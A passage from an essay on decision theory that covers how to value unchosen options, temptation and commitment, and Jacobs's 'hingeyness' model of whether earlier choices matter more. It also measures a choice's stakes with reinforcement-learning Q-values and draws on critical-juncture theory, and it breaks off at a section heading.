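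Foster also shows that counting options can be a limiting case of the approach based on uncertain tastes. In 1995 Kenneth Arrow proposed measuring freedom by the expected value of a menu's best item. If every possible ranking of the items is equally likely, and an item's worth under a ranking is the number of items it beats or ties with, then longer menus always have higher expected value. So for someone who has no idea what they will want, ranking menus by length gives the same order as ranking them by expected value. But people rarely know so little about their future tastes. Someone choosing a restaurant may not know whether they will want salad or steak, but can be confident they won't want spoiled fish.

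Nehring and Puppe (1999), in *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, take a position between counting options and predicting tastes. They keep the structure of Kreps's theorem but let the list of tastes include any that would be reasonable or legitimate to have, even those the chooser is certain not to have. Jill may have no wish to be a nurse, but a reasonable person in her position could, so being able to become one adds to her opportunities. An option that nobody could reasonably prefer adds nothing, so they reject the principle, which counting requires, that a longer menu is always strictly better.

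This reading also changes which tastes belong on the list. A compromise between two reasonable rankings is plausibly reasonable too, but a compromise between two likely moods may be unlikely. In the film example, the person ranks the three films in opposite orders when lively and when tired, and a ranking with the comedy on top lies between the two. The comedy could therefore add to the person's opportunities, even though it adds nothing to the expected value of Saturday evening.

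Nehring and Puppe's approach seems the most plausible account of why unchosen options matter, but someone has to decide which preferences are reasonable, because the mathematics doesn't determine that.

### When fewer options are better

Kreps assumed that a longer menu is never worse. Ulysses is a counterexample, and *Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) gives a more ordinary one. In the morning, a person would prefer a vegetarian lunch to a hamburger but knows they will crave the hamburger by lunchtime. They may therefore prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve hamburgers.

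Gul and Pesendorfer use two scales. One, u, measures how good each meal is as judged in the morning, and the other, v, measures how tempting it is at lunchtime. The value of a menu is

V(menu) = max(u + v) − max(v)

where each maximum is over the items on the menu. The person eats the meal with the highest u + v, and the value of the menu is that meal's u, minus the gap in temptation between it and the most tempting item available. The gap is the cost of self-control.

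Suppose the vegetarian meal has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and the hamburger has a u of 4 and a v of 3. A menu with only the vegetarian meal is worth 10. If the hamburger is also available, the person still eats the vegetarian meal, because its u + v is 10 and the hamburger's is 7, but resisting the hamburger takes away 3, so the menu is worth only 7. If the hamburger's v is 8, its u + v is 12, so the person eats it, and the menu is worth 4, the same as a menu with only the hamburger.

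In the first of these cases, the hamburger does harm even if no one eats it. This conflicts with Ahn and Sarver's assumption that people care about a menu only for what they will choose from it. People who expect others to judge them may also want fewer options. In *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026), a person compares what they achieve with what they could have achieved with perfect hindsight, so an extra option can make them look worse if it improves the best possible result more than it improves their own.

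Gul and Pesendorfer assume that if one menu is at least as good as another, a menu that combines them is no better than the first and no worse than the second. Dekel and colleagues point out that this fails if a person may face more than one temptation. Suppose a healthy snack is worth 10, and chocolate and crisps are worth 2 each. The person has a one-in-four chance of craving something sweet and giving in, and the same chance of craving something salty and giving in. A cupboard with the healthy snack and chocolate is worth 8, as is one with the healthy snack and crisps, but one with all three is worth only 6. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), by the same three economists, develops this criticism at length.

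The 2001 model of Dekel and colleagues covers both kinds of case by dropping the assumption that longer menus are never worse. A menu's value is still a sum over possible later tastes, but some tastes can now have negative weight. The more the person's later self would like the best item on the menu, the more the person wants that menu today if the taste has positive weight, and the less they want it if the weight is negative. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula has one taste of each kind, with u + v counting positively and v negatively. In the general model a person can have many of both, so they may want a wide choice of main courses but no desserts.

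### When the later chooser picks badly

In the forest example, keeping the forest was equally likely to be worth 320 or 60, and clearing it later was worth 140. Suppose today's planner can also make the forest a permanent reserve, which removes the later choice and is worth 190 on average. Today's planner could instead leave the decision to a later planner, who will know whether keeping the forest is worth 320 or 60.

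| What the later planner does | Good case | Bad case | Expected value | Compared with a permanent reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better action | 320 | 140 | 230 | +40 |
| Tosses a coin | 230 | 100 | 165 | −25 |
| Always clears the forest | 140 | 140 | 140 | −50 |
| Picks the worse action | 140 | 60 | 100 | −90 |

The later planner has the same two options and the same information in every row. By today's values, though, being able to choose later adds 40 if the planner chooses well and subtracts 90 if they always choose the worse action. If the only worry is that they may clear the forest regardless, a loss of 50, today's planner should leave the choice open only if the chance of a good choice is more than 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

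It may be possible to leave some choices open and remove others. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) study a person deciding how far to restrict their own future spending. The person has a reason to stay flexible because they will learn something about how much they need the money when the time comes to spend it. They also have a reason to commit, since at that time they will give later consumption only a fraction β of the weight they now think it deserves.

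In the simplest version, the later self's immediate need for money is either low or high. The person should let their later self choose between spending more and spending less if β is at least as large as the ratio of the low need to the high one, and should otherwise fix the amount in advance. With needs of 0.8 and 1.2, for example, the ratio is two thirds, so someone who expects to give the future only half its proper weight (β = 0.5) should fix the amount. A person should leave their later self less freedom the more they expect to disagree with it, and more freedom the more their needs may vary.

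When needs can take any value within a range, the best plan always limits how much the people with the greatest need can spend. Under some conditions on how needs are distributed, a minimum level of saving is the only restriction needed. Removing the worst options can therefore be better than leaving everything open or deciding everything now.

### When the later chooser is someone else

Amador and colleagues apply the same reasoning to cases where one person or group limits another's choices. Citizens who want some public spending, but less than their governments do, may want a constitutional spending cap. A parent or a state that partly disagrees with young people about schooling may set a minimum. In these cases, as with saving, the later chooser will know something useful but has different aims. A generation deciding what to leave to its successors is in much the same position, so the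 calculation for the forest applies to it too.

The tastes in Kreps's theorem are inferred from how today's chooser ranks menus. If that chooser is choosing for people a century from now, the theorem describes what the chooser expects those people to want, which isn't evidence of what they will want. Ahn and Sarver propose checking a person's predictions about their own tastes by repeating the choice and comparing the predictions with behaviour. A generation can't do this for its successors, because it can't observe their tastes or repeat the choice.

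Whether to leave more options also depends on whose values should count. In the film example, the person is glad to satisfy whichever mood they turn out to be in, because both moods are their own. If a later generation clears the forest because it cares more about farmland than today's planner does, the planner can call this a bad choice or accept that the choice was that generation's to make. Different values are a reason to remove options on the first view and to leave more on the second, and the theorems apply equally well to both.

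The case for commitment is also weaker between people than within one person. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the diner is clearly better off without the hamburger option, because the diner's preferences never change and the craving is only a burden. They contrast this with Robert Strotz's older model, in which earlier and later selves have different preferences. There, removing an option is a clear improvement only if it makes every self better off. Later generations are more like Strotz's selves. Unlike Ulysses, who asks his crew to tie him to the mast, people not yet born can't consent to having their options removed.

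*Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) gives a reason to leave people large menus if their own preferences are what counts. It compares rules for making joint decisions under which nobody gains by misstating what they want, and assumes that any outcome could turn out to be a person's favourite. Basteck and Lojkine prove that one set of rules leaves a person at least as well off as another, whatever everyone wants, if and only if it always gives that person a menu that includes everything on the other. A person without any freedom, such as the slave of a kind master, can therefore do well under some preferences but not under all of them. Their setting has no later generations, but the reasoning is relevant to them. Someone who removes an option from a successor's menu, and adds nothing, risks removing the one the successor would have wanted most.

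Basteck and Lojkine also distinguish freedom, which is a person's influence over outcomes that matter to them, from power, which is their influence over outcomes that matter to others. A person choosing a film to watch alone has only freedom. A generation that inherits a forest has both, because if it clears the forest, no later generation will have it. Respect for that generation's freedom is therefore not enough to justify leaving it every option, since some options would take choices away from later generations.

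## Whether a narrowing range of outcomes makes earlier choices matter more

One reason to think the earliest choices mattered most is that more was still possible when people made them. *A Toy Model of Hingeyness*, a post by Bob Jacobs (2020) on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts this idea into numbers. "Hingeyness" is forum slang for how well a time fits the description "hinge of history". One way to measure it is by the range of outcomes, the gap between the best and worst total value still reachable.

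### A tree with three years

In Jacobs's decision tree, all life ends after three years. Each year has a value, and people choose between two possibilities for the second year and again for the third. The first year is worth 1, and the second can be worth 2 or 3. Choosing 2 leads to a third year worth 7 or 8, and choosing 3 leads to a third year worth 0 or 6.

| History | Total value |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 7 | 10 |
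| 1, 2, 8 | 11 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 4 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 10 |

At the start, the range of possible values runs from 4 to 11, a gap of 7. Jacobs counts value from the current year onwards, so the range is 9 to 10 after people choose 2, a gap of 1, and 3 to 9 after they choose 3, a gap of 6. Someone who looks only one year ahead will choose 3, because 3 is more than 2, but backward induction finds the best history, which is 1, 2, 8.

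### Why the range cannot widen

The gap shrank on both branches, and on a complete tree it can never grow. Take any year and a later year on the same path. Every complete history that passes through the later year also passes through the earlier one, so every total that is reachable later was reachable before. The best total still reachable can't be higher than the earlier best, and the worst can't be lower than the earlier worst. If R is the set of reachable totals,

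R(later) ⊆ R(earlier), so max R(later) − min R(later) ≤ max R(earlier) − min R(earlier).

This proof totals the value of whole histories, whereas Jacobs leaves out the years that have passed. The gap between the best and worst totals is the same either way, because all the histories still reachable share the same past, so leaving it out subtracts the same amount from both.

The proof also holds when values are negative. A commenter doubted this and asked why one of the final years couldn't be worth −100. If −100 replaces the 0, the range at the start runs from −96 to 11, a gap of 107, and after people choose 3 it runs from −97 to 9, a gap of 106. Jacobs's exception for negative values applies to a different claim, that the best and worst totals from now on can't both rise as time passes. They can both rise if the year that just ended was bad enough. If the first year is worth −5 instead of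 1, the range at the start is −2 to 5, and after people choose 2 it is 9 to 10, so the gap still shrinks, from 7 to 1.

Another commenter objected that utility has no natural zero, so it makes no sense to call a value negative. The choice of zero doesn't matter if all histories are equally long, because adding the same amount to every year raises every total equally, but it does matter if some histories end early. Three years worth 10 each total 30, which beats 28 for four years worth 7 each, but if every year is worth 5 more, the longer history wins by 48 to 45. In another of Jacobs's trees, the best history (1, 2, 402) is also the first to end, so its ranking as best depends on where zero is. Wherever zero is, the range can't widen.

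By this measure, no choice matters more than an earlier one on the same path. But this follows from the measure alone and is true of every complete tree, including one where a thousand years of choices make no difference to how anything turns out. It is therefore not evidence about any actual history. One commenter also pointed out that a wide range of possible outcomes doesn't give anyone control over which of them happens.

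The result doesn't cover years on different branches. The commenter who asked about −100 wondered whether a late choice on one branch could have a wider range than an earlier choice on another, and it can. Suppose the third year worth 6, which is now the final year, were followed by a fourth year worth 0 or 50. The third year would then have a gap of 50, while the second year on the other branch has a gap of 1. But no history contains both years, so this doesn't help anyone compare their own time with their past.

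Jacobs also assumes that the universe will end and does not loop. If history goes on forever, the totals may be infinite, and the difference between two infinite totals is undefined.

### Losing the best outcomes and losing the worst

Jacobs wrote the post to separate several things people might mean by hingeyness, and did not argue that the width of the range was the right one. The table applies some of the alternatives to the three-year tree, counting whole histories. Choosing 2 narrows the range from 4–11 to 10–11, and choosing 3 narrows it to 4–10.

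| What it measures | Jacobs's label | Choosing 2 | Choosing 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap that remains | Hinge broadness | 1 | 6 |
| How much the gap narrows | Hinge reduction | 6 | 1 |
| How much the best total falls | Top-reduction | 0 | 1 |
| How much the worst total rises | Bottom-reduction | 6 | 0 |

Choosing 2 narrows the range six times as much as choosing 3, but it rules out the worst history (the 4) and keeps the best (the 11). Jacobs calls losses from the top of the range bad and losses from the bottom good. Someone who simply tried to keep the range as wide as possible would choose 3, which removes very little but gives up the 11 and keeps the 4.

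Jacobs also suggests that a broad range gives people slack, meaning room to accept something worse now for the sake of something better later. In this tree, the later choice is worth more where the range is broader. After choosing 3, picking the better final year gives 6, while tossing a coin gives 3 on average. After choosing 2, the corresponding figures are 8 and 7.5. But choosing 2 is still better whether people pick the final year well or toss a coin.

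In a comment, Jacobs added the term "hinge shift" for a range that moves up or down, and called a downward shift bad. In the example, the first year is worth 10, the second is worth 0, and the last can be worth anything from 0 to 10. The range of remaining value is 10 to 20 at the start and 0 to 10 a year later, so it drops by 10 without changing width. Nothing has been lost, because the good first year is now in the past and the total for the whole history will still be between 10 and 20. When whole histories are counted on a fixed tree, the best possible total can't rise and the worst can't fall, so a range that keeps its width can't move. The drop in the example equals the value of the year that has ended, so a better first year would produce a larger drop.

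### How the remaining outcomes are spread

In the same example, the number of possible endings and their probabilities change while the width of the range stays the same. At the start there are four possible endings, and if they are equally likely, the best one has a 25 per cent chance. A year later only the best and the worst are left, with a 50 per cent chance each.

Jacobs uses the term "hinge precipiceness" for how polarised the remaining outcomes are, and thinks many people have this in mind when they talk about the hinge of history. The range of outcomes may be smaller than it was in earlier eras, but very good and very bad outcomes are more likely than ever, with little in between.

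Jacobs gives no formula for polarisation. One candidate is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose four outcomes worth 0, 4, 6 and 10 are equally likely, and the next step will leave either 0 and 10 or 4 and 6. The variance is 13 before that step and either 25 or 1 after it. So polarisation, unlike the width of the range, can increase along a path, and a late choice can be the most precipitous.

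The law of total variance limits this, because the average variance after a step, weighted by the probability of each branch, can't exceed the variance before it. In this example, the average of 25 and 1 is exactly 13. People may find that their outlook has become more polarised, but if they measure polarisation by variance, it would have been inconsistent to expect this on average.

### The distance between two distributions

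Commenters on the post suggested measuring how much a choice alters the whole probability distribution of total value, which would respond to all of these changes. They proposed treating the narrowing of the range as a rough guide to this measure. One thought the Wasserstein distance would be the easiest version to use. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread along a line, this distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved multiplied by how far it moves.

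In the three-year tree, with all four histories equally likely, the total has a one-quarter chance of being 4, a one-half chance of being 10 and a one-quarter chance of being 11. After people choose 2, the total is equally likely to be 10 or 11. Turning the first distribution into the second requires moving a quarter of the probability from 4 to 10 and another quarter from 10 to 11, so the distance between them is a quarter of 6 plus a quarter of 1, or 1.75. After people choose 3, the total is equally likely to be 4 or 10, and the distance from the first distribution is also 1.75.

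The two distances are equal even though choosing 2 raises the average total from 8.75 to 10.5 and choosing 3 lowers it to 7. Distance therefore measures how much a choice changed the outlook, but not whether the change was for the better.

The distance between distributions detects changes that the range misses. When four outcomes worth 0, 4, 6 and 10 become two worth 0 and 10, the range stays the same, but the distribution moves by a distance of 2. This measure also gives sensible answers in a commenter's two test cases. In the first, people choose between two branches that each have many outcomes worth 0, but one branch also has an outcome worth −1,000 and the other has one worth 1,000. That choice changes the distribution a lot. In the second, each branch has many outcomes worth 0 and one worth 10, so the choice makes almost no difference.

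However, a comparison of before and after depends on what people expected. If everyone already knew that people would choose 2, the distribution is the same before and after the choice, so the distance is zero, even though the choice itself is no different. Comparing the options with each other is better, because the distance between the distribution that follows from 2 and the one that follows from 3 is 3.5 regardless of what anyone expected.

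The distance also depends on how likely each later step is. Jacobs starts by treating all paths as equally likely, but allows them to have different weights. Without those weights, the answer depends on how someone draws the tree. Suppose the final year worth 8 comes in two versions that differ only in the colour of a front door. There are now five paths, two of which total 11, and the average at the start rises from 8.75 to 9.2. The range is still 4 to 11. The range is easier to calculate because it needs no probabilities, but for the same reason a very unlikely outcome can affect it as much as a likely one.

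In October 2020, Jacobs added a note to the post saying that the model was too simplistic and that a new one was on the way.

### Trees that gain branches

The proof that the range can't widen assumes the tree is complete from the start. The economist Peter Hammond has long studied decisions for which nobody can draw such a tree. In *Schumpeterian Innovation in Modelling Decisions, Games, and Economic Behaviour*, Hammond (2007) noted that standard models need a fixed set of possible states that includes everything that might happen, although people can't foresee everything. He proposed "decision jungles", in which the set of states changes over time. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2026) develops the idea into a theory of "enlivened" trees, which gain branches that were missing from the original model.

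Hammond uses the story of Odysseus and the Sirens as an example of how a decision tree can grow, though most writers use it to discuss changing tastes. Earlier sailors thought they had two options, to pass near the Sirens' island and get home early or to avoid it and get home late. Those who went near discovered another branch, on which they stayed to listen and died. The sorceress Circe warned Odysseus about that branch and suggested better ones. Everyone aboard could block their ears with wax, or everyone except Odysseus could, and he could listen safely while tied to the mast.

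Suppose getting home late is worth 5, getting home early is worth 8 and dying is worth 0. The earlier sailors would have put the range at 5 to 8, a gap of 3. They would have thought that once they steered for the island, only the 8 was left. In fact they could still get either 8 or 0, so the gap had grown from 3 to 8.

Hammond builds up such trees from small additions. He inserts a new point on the branch between one point, n, and the next, m. An uncertain event at the new point determines whether things continue to m as before or turn off into a new subtree. An earlier version of the paper (2025) compares this to grafting. Hammond also allows a new subtree to replace an endpoint, for cases where what looked like the end was not. People can make further additions to the parts they have already added, as Circe did.

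The proof requires every total reachable from the new point to be among those reachable from n, and a graft breaks this step. The totals reachable from the new point are those reachable from m plus those on the graft. The totals from m are also reachable from n, but those on the graft may not be, because the graft wasn't on the tree when people worked out the range at n. The range at the new point can be wider than the one they calculated at n if any total on the graft is better than the old best or worse than the old worst, but not otherwise.

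The proof works again once people recalculate the range at n on the enlarged tree, because the outcomes on the graft then count as reachable from n too. On that tree, the sailors' range before they chose a route was 0 to 8, although they would have said it was 5 to 8.

Someone could therefore defend the result by saying that a complete tree always exists, whether or not anyone knows what is on it, and that reachable outcomes only ever disappear from it. Hammond is wary of this argument. He objects that a real decision maker couldn't formulate the set of states that other theories of unforeseen events rely on, which must be large enough to include everything conceivable. He likens such a set to the Aleph in a story by Jorge Luis Borges, a point in a cellar from which one can see every other point in the universe.

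But Hammond's analysis covers only finite trees with finitely many additions, so each process he considers ends with a final tree, on which the range can't widen. His argument is a good one about what people can know and plan with, but it doesn't show that once-impossible outcomes later become possible. On a complete tree, the range was at least as wide in the Bronze Age as it is now, though nobody living then could have drawn that tree or used it to make choices.

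Chess shows the difference between the complete tree of possible games and the tree a player has in mind. Its rules are fixed and the complete tree exists, even though it is far too large to draw. In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then world champion, was playing the program Deep Fritz when he made a queen move that allowed checkmate on the next move. He had been planning the queen move for five moves and had rechecked his calculations after each one, but his own tree left out the checkmate, which had been on the complete tree all along. Hammond thinks Kramnik became so fixed on his earlier model of the game that he failed to revise it.

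The range that people calculate can widen even if nothing surprises them, because they usually have to cut the tree short. A chess player looks a few moves ahead and then judges how good the resulting positions are. Hammond recommends something similar for decisions in general. The decision maker estimates what each missing part of the tree would be worth if analysed in full, and then works backwards as usual. This is a sensible way to choose, but it hides some of the range. If the missing part will turn out to be worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability, the right estimate is 5. When people get closer and fill in the details, that 5 becomes a range of 0 to 10.

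In the procedure Hammond describes, people repeatedly discard the parts of the tree they can no longer reach, use the saved effort to model the rest in more detail, and then make their next decision. The range of outcomes on their own tree may narrow and widen many times as they do this, while the range on the complete tree only narrows.

New branches also make the distance between distributions a less reliable measure of how much a decision matters. Suppose people expect an outcome worth 0 or 10, with equal probability, and then discover a one-in-ten chance of an outcome worth −1,000. Under reverse Bayesianism, a principle Hammond takes from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, the old outcomes keep their relative probabilities, so each now has a 45 per cent chance. The distribution has moved by 100.5, although nobody has made a choice. Comparing the outlook before and after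 a decision can therefore mix up the effects of the decision with the effects of what people learned at the same time. By that measure, a century in which people discovered many dangers could seem very important even if nothing they did made much difference.

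## Measuring a choice by the difference it makes

The stakes of a choice are the difference in expected value between its best and worst actions, given how later people will choose. Anything that would happen whichever action people took does not affect the stakes.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the part of computer science in which programs learn by trial and error, have a standard notation for this. Let h be a point in a decision tree, a an action available there, and π a rule for how everyone will choose afterwards. Q^π(h, a) is then the expected total value if someone takes action a at h and later choosers follow π. The stakes at h are

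stakes(h) = max Q^π(h, a) − min Q^π(h, a)

where the maximum and minimum are over the actions available at h. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes earlier work that used this formula to find the important moments in a program's behaviour, so that people could see how it acts.

*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) also defines Q*, the value of an action if everyone afterwards chooses as well as possible, which can be found by backward induction. Q* is the natural value to use for a planner who will make all the later choices, but it can be a very poor measure of the stakes if other people will make those choices.

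*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should act and when they should hold back, points out that adding the same amount to the value of every action changes neither the best action nor the gap between any two. Past value is the same whichever action is chosen, so the stakes are the same whether one counts the value of the whole of history or only of the years still to come.

### The three-year tree again

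In Jacobs's tree, choosing 2 leads to a total of 10 or 11, and choosing 3 leads to 4 or 10. The stakes of that first choice depend on what people will do in the final year.

| What later people do | Value of choosing 2 | Value of choosing 3 | Stakes of the first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose well | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 10.5 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Choose the worst | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Choose well after 2, the worst after 3 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
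| Choose the worst after 2, well after 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The tree and its range of 4 to 11 are the same in every row, but the stakes vary from 0 to 7. The stakes of the final choice don't vary this way because nobody chooses after it. They are 6 if people chose 3 earlier and 1 if they chose 2.

Suppose later people will choose well. If someone picks 3, the stakes rise from 1 for that choice to 6 for the next one, while the range narrows from 7 to 6. So earlier choices don't always matter more, even though more was still possible when people made them.

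The range limits the stakes. The expected value of an action is an average of totals that are still reachable, so it lies between the worst and the best of them, and the expected values of two actions can't differ by more than the range. On a complete tree, this limit never rises over time. The stakes equal the range at the last choice if no chance events follow, but at earlier choices they may be anywhere below it.

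In the fourth row, the first choice has the highest stakes the range allows, because it changes how well people choose later. For example, a country's choice between two constitutions could matter enormously even if both permit exactly the same laws, because one might tend to bring careful people into office and the other reckless ones.

Assuming that later people will choose well can also hide losses that build up. *Evolution of Q Values for Deep Q Learning in Stable Baselines* (2020) warns that small losses can add up if a program keeps choosing wrongly, even if its actions at each step are nearly equal in value when the best possible choices are assumed to follow. In Jacobs's tree, choosing 3 reduces the value by 1 and then choosing 0 reduces it by another 6, which accounts for the gap of 7 between the best history and the worst. Suppose people face a hundred yearly decisions, and a mistake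 in any of them loses 1 and affects nothing else. Each decision has stakes of only 1, but people who get them all wrong lose 100, even though no single year was especially important.

### Wide ranges without control

Commenters on Jacobs's post described several cases in which the range is wide but the chooser has no control. In one, ten two-way choices lead to 1,024 identical subtrees, and an eleventh choice determines the outcome. If the good outcome is worth 10 and the bad one 0, the range is 10 at each of the eleven choices. But the first ten have stakes of 0, provided the eleventh person would choose the same way in every subtree, and the eleventh has stakes of 10.

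The commenter who described that case also imagined a game in which eleven players take turns playing a 0 or a 1, and each can see all the earlier moves. If the number of 1s is odd, everyone wins a prize, say one worth 100. Both results are reachable until the last move, so the range is 100 for every player, but the stakes depend on how the later players behave.

If the last player wants the prize, they will count the 1s so far and play whatever makes the total odd. Nothing the first ten players do can change the result, so their stakes are 0 and the last player's are 100.

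If the later players choose 0 or 1 at random with equal chances, an odd total is as likely as an even one whatever an earlier player does, so that player's stakes are again 0. This is true even if only one later player chooses this way. If the chances are unequal, earlier moves have some effect. Suppose every later player has a 90 per cent chance of playing a 1. A player's stakes are then 100 multiplied by 0.8 once for each player still to come, which is about 11 for the first player and 80 for the tenth. The stakes rise with every turn, but the range stays the same.

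If the later players will play their favourite numbers regardless of the prize, and everyone knows those numbers, the first player can work out which move will make the total odd. The first player's stakes are therefore 100, and by the same reasoning so are everyone else's. The range doesn't narrow until the last move, so measuring importance by how much it narrows would wrongly imply that only the last move counts. The stakes of all eleven moves add up to 1,100 for a prize worth 100, so stakes can't be used to divide up the credit.

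Data analysts have a similar problem. They make many decisions, such as whether to drop incomplete records and which statistical model to use, and want to know which ones their result depends on. Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026), in *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, propose holding all the other decisions fixed and measuring how much the result varies across the options for one decision. They repeat this for every combination of the other decisions, then take the average or, for a worst-case analysis, the maximum. The two measures can rank decisions differently, because a decision that makes little difference on average may make a large difference in a rare combination.

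The order of the decisions does not affect this method's results. In the eleven-player game, every move has an importance of 100, since changing any move while keeping the others fixed changes the result. In Jacobs's tree, if we pair the better final years of the two branches with each other, and likewise the worse ones, both choices have an importance of 3.5 on average and 6 at most. The method makes sense for an analysis in which every combination is a plausible way to proceed. It works less well for history, because later people see what earlier people did and adjust, as the last player does when they want the prize.

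Harrison Durland used a game played on four computers to object to the idea that earlier decisions matter more. At the start, only computer 1 works. One option adds 5 points and turns on computer 2, and the other adds 3 points and turns on computer 3. Computers 2 and 3 offer options worth between 1 and 10 points. Computer 4 also turns on, whatever the player did, and offers a choice between losing 976,000 points and gaining 865,000.

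Suppose the player uses computer 4 and whichever of computers 2 and 3 is on. The range at the start is 1,841,011 points, slightly wider than at any later time. The stakes of the choice on computer 1 are 2 points if the player will do equally well on computers 2 and 3, and at most 11 if that choice doesn't affect what the player does on computer 4. The stakes on computer 4 are 1,841,000 points. Durland accepted that one could draw all this as a tree, but thought this would lose the idea that some decisions are available and important regardless of what people decide elsewhere. Comparing the actions at each point in the tree keeps that idea.

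### What losing an option does to the stakes

Suppose people must choose today between A, which yields 10, and B, which yields 0. How much the choice matters depends on what they can do about it tomorrow.

| What is possible tomorrow | Value of A | Value of B | Stakes today |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can correct B at a cost of 1, and will | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Nobody can correct B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| The good outcome is lost either way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

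Taking away the chance to correct B raises today's stakes from 1 to 10, because people can no longer repair a mistake. Taking away the good outcome as well lowers the stakes to 0, because the right choice no longer leads to anything better. Losing options can therefore make a choice matter more or less.

In the first row, most of the danger lies in tomorrow's decision. If people choose B today, they can correct it tomorrow for a result of 9 or leave it for a result of 0, so tomorrow's decision has stakes of 9. If they could correct it on any of the next five days with the same result, and would do so on the last day if they hadn't already, the stakes would be 0 on each of the first four days and 9 on the fifth. A period can matter because it contains the last chance to fix something that went wrong much earlier.

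Later people may not correct a mistake even if they can. If the probability that they will is q, B is worth 9q and today's stakes are 10 − 9q, which is 5.5 when q is one half. They may also undo a good choice. If they prefer B and can switch to it freely, today's stakes are 0, because the result will be B whatever people do now. Making A permanent would then raise the stakes to 10.

Political scientists who study how institutions develop have a related idea, the critical juncture. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines it as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect some outcome than before or afterwards. Constraints loosen, so leaders have more feasible options than usual. Their choices then start a process that narrows what anyone can do later. In this account, people's options and the stakes grow together in the middle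 of a long history. That is compatible with the proof that the range on a complete tree never widens, because what grows is the set of actions available at the time.

Capoccia and Kelemen argue that a critical juncture need not lead to any change. Some European democracies came close to collapse between the world wars but survived, and a researcher who studied only the ones that collapsed would learn less about which decisions mattered. Likewise, the stakes of a choice depend on what could have followed from each action, regardless of what happened. They also insist that a juncture is critical only for particular institutions. For example, a few years may transform a country's party system but leave its form of government unchanged.

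In García-Montoya and Mahoney's *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* (2019), an event is critical only if it was both unexpected and an important cause of the outcome. To be important enough, it must be well over halfway to being either necessary or sufficient for the outcome, and more than trivially both. Suppose people in Jacobs's tree chose 3 and ended up with a total of 4. Choosing 3 was fully necessary, since no history without it totals 4, and if a coin flip settled the final year, it was 50 per cent sufficient. But if everyone had expected the choice, it would not count as critical. Requiring an event to be unexpected is reasonable for a historian explaining a surprising outcome, but it shouldn't affect how we judge what depends on a decision, because a predictable choice can have the same stakes as an unpredictable one.

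### Best compared with what?

If we measure the stakes of a choice by comparing the best action with the worst, almost every moment of driving on a two-lane road has enormous stakes, because the driver could steer into the oncoming traffic. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* found a similar result in a small version of the game Pac-Man. When the aim was to eat, the formula picked out positions right next to the food, because eating it is much better than moving away. But nobody would expect Pac-Man to need guidance in those positions.

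One alternative is to compare the best action with the default, which is what the chooser would otherwise do. The driver would stay in the lane anyway, so the stakes measured this way are close to 0. This gap measures how much good advice could achieve. That makes it more useful for comparing periods, since people in any period could do something terrible if they tried. One weakness is that someone has to decide what the default is. Another is that the gap is 0 whenever people were going to choose correctly, even if a great deal depends on their choice.

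Other researchers compare the best action with the average one, a measure that *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) credits to Huang and colleagues (2018). Suppose one panel has 99 buttons worth 10 and one worth 0, and a second panel has 99 buttons worth 0 and one worth 10. The gap between best and worst is 10 on both panels. The gap between best and average is 0.1 on the first, where almost any button will do, and 9.9 on the second, where a random press would almost certainly miss the valuable one.

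*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) uses the variance of the actions' expected values, treating every action as equally likely. This variance is 0.99 on both panels, so it doesn't separate them either. It can be interpreted as the average amount by which taking an action reduces the variance of the final result. In Jacobs's tree, if coins settle both choices, the variance of the total is about 7.7 before the first choice and averages about 4.6 after it. The difference of about 3.1 is the variance of the two expected values, which are 10.5 for choosing 2 and 7 for choosing 3.

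The gap between the best action and the second best shows how precisely someone needs to judge a choice. *Agents' Last Doubt* shows that a chooser will pick the best action if its lead over the next best is larger than the largest error in the chooser's estimates of the differences between actions. A choice between two excellent options and one terrible one can have very high stakes and still be easy to get right.

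All of these comparisons also require a list of actions. In *What's a(t) stake?*, an article on whether the stakes affect what people can know, Baumann (2024) would leave out actions that a person has never thought of. Someone worried about a cheque bouncing might be able to avoid the problem with a very complex financial transaction, but Baumann finds it implausible that this unnoticed possibility lowers the stakes. Deciding which actions to leave out is harder for a whole civilisation, because people could have discovered many of the options they missed.

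### One person's share in a collective choice

A committee of five decides by majority between two plans, one worth 100 and the other 0. The committee's choice has stakes of 100. The stakes of one member's vote depend on how the other four vote. If they vote by tossing coins, they will split evenly 37.5 per cent of the time, so the fifth vote has stakes of 37.5. If the vote is going to be three to two, each of the three in the majority could reverse it and has stakes of 100, while each of the two in the minority has stakes of 0. If it is going to be unanimous, each member's vote has stakes of 0, although the committee's choice still has stakes of 100.

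Voting theorists make the shares add up by imagining the members joining a coalition one at a time, in every possible order, and crediting whichever member turns it from losing to winning. This method gives each of the five members a fifth of the credit. These shares may describe the members' power fairly, but they don't measure the difference any one member makes by voting one way or the other.

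Capoccia and Kelemen illustrate how much the shares can vary. The economist Brian Arthur imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Small accidents, such as a dog running into the road, put one side slightly ahead, and everyone ends up driving on it. Each driver has very little effect on the result. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that, in reality, political leaders often made the decision. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread the French standard to much of Europe. The same outcome can depend on thousands of people with low stakes or on a few with very high ones. So even if a generation's choices matter a great deal, any particular person's may not.

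### What the chooser knows, and how easily anyone can affect the choice

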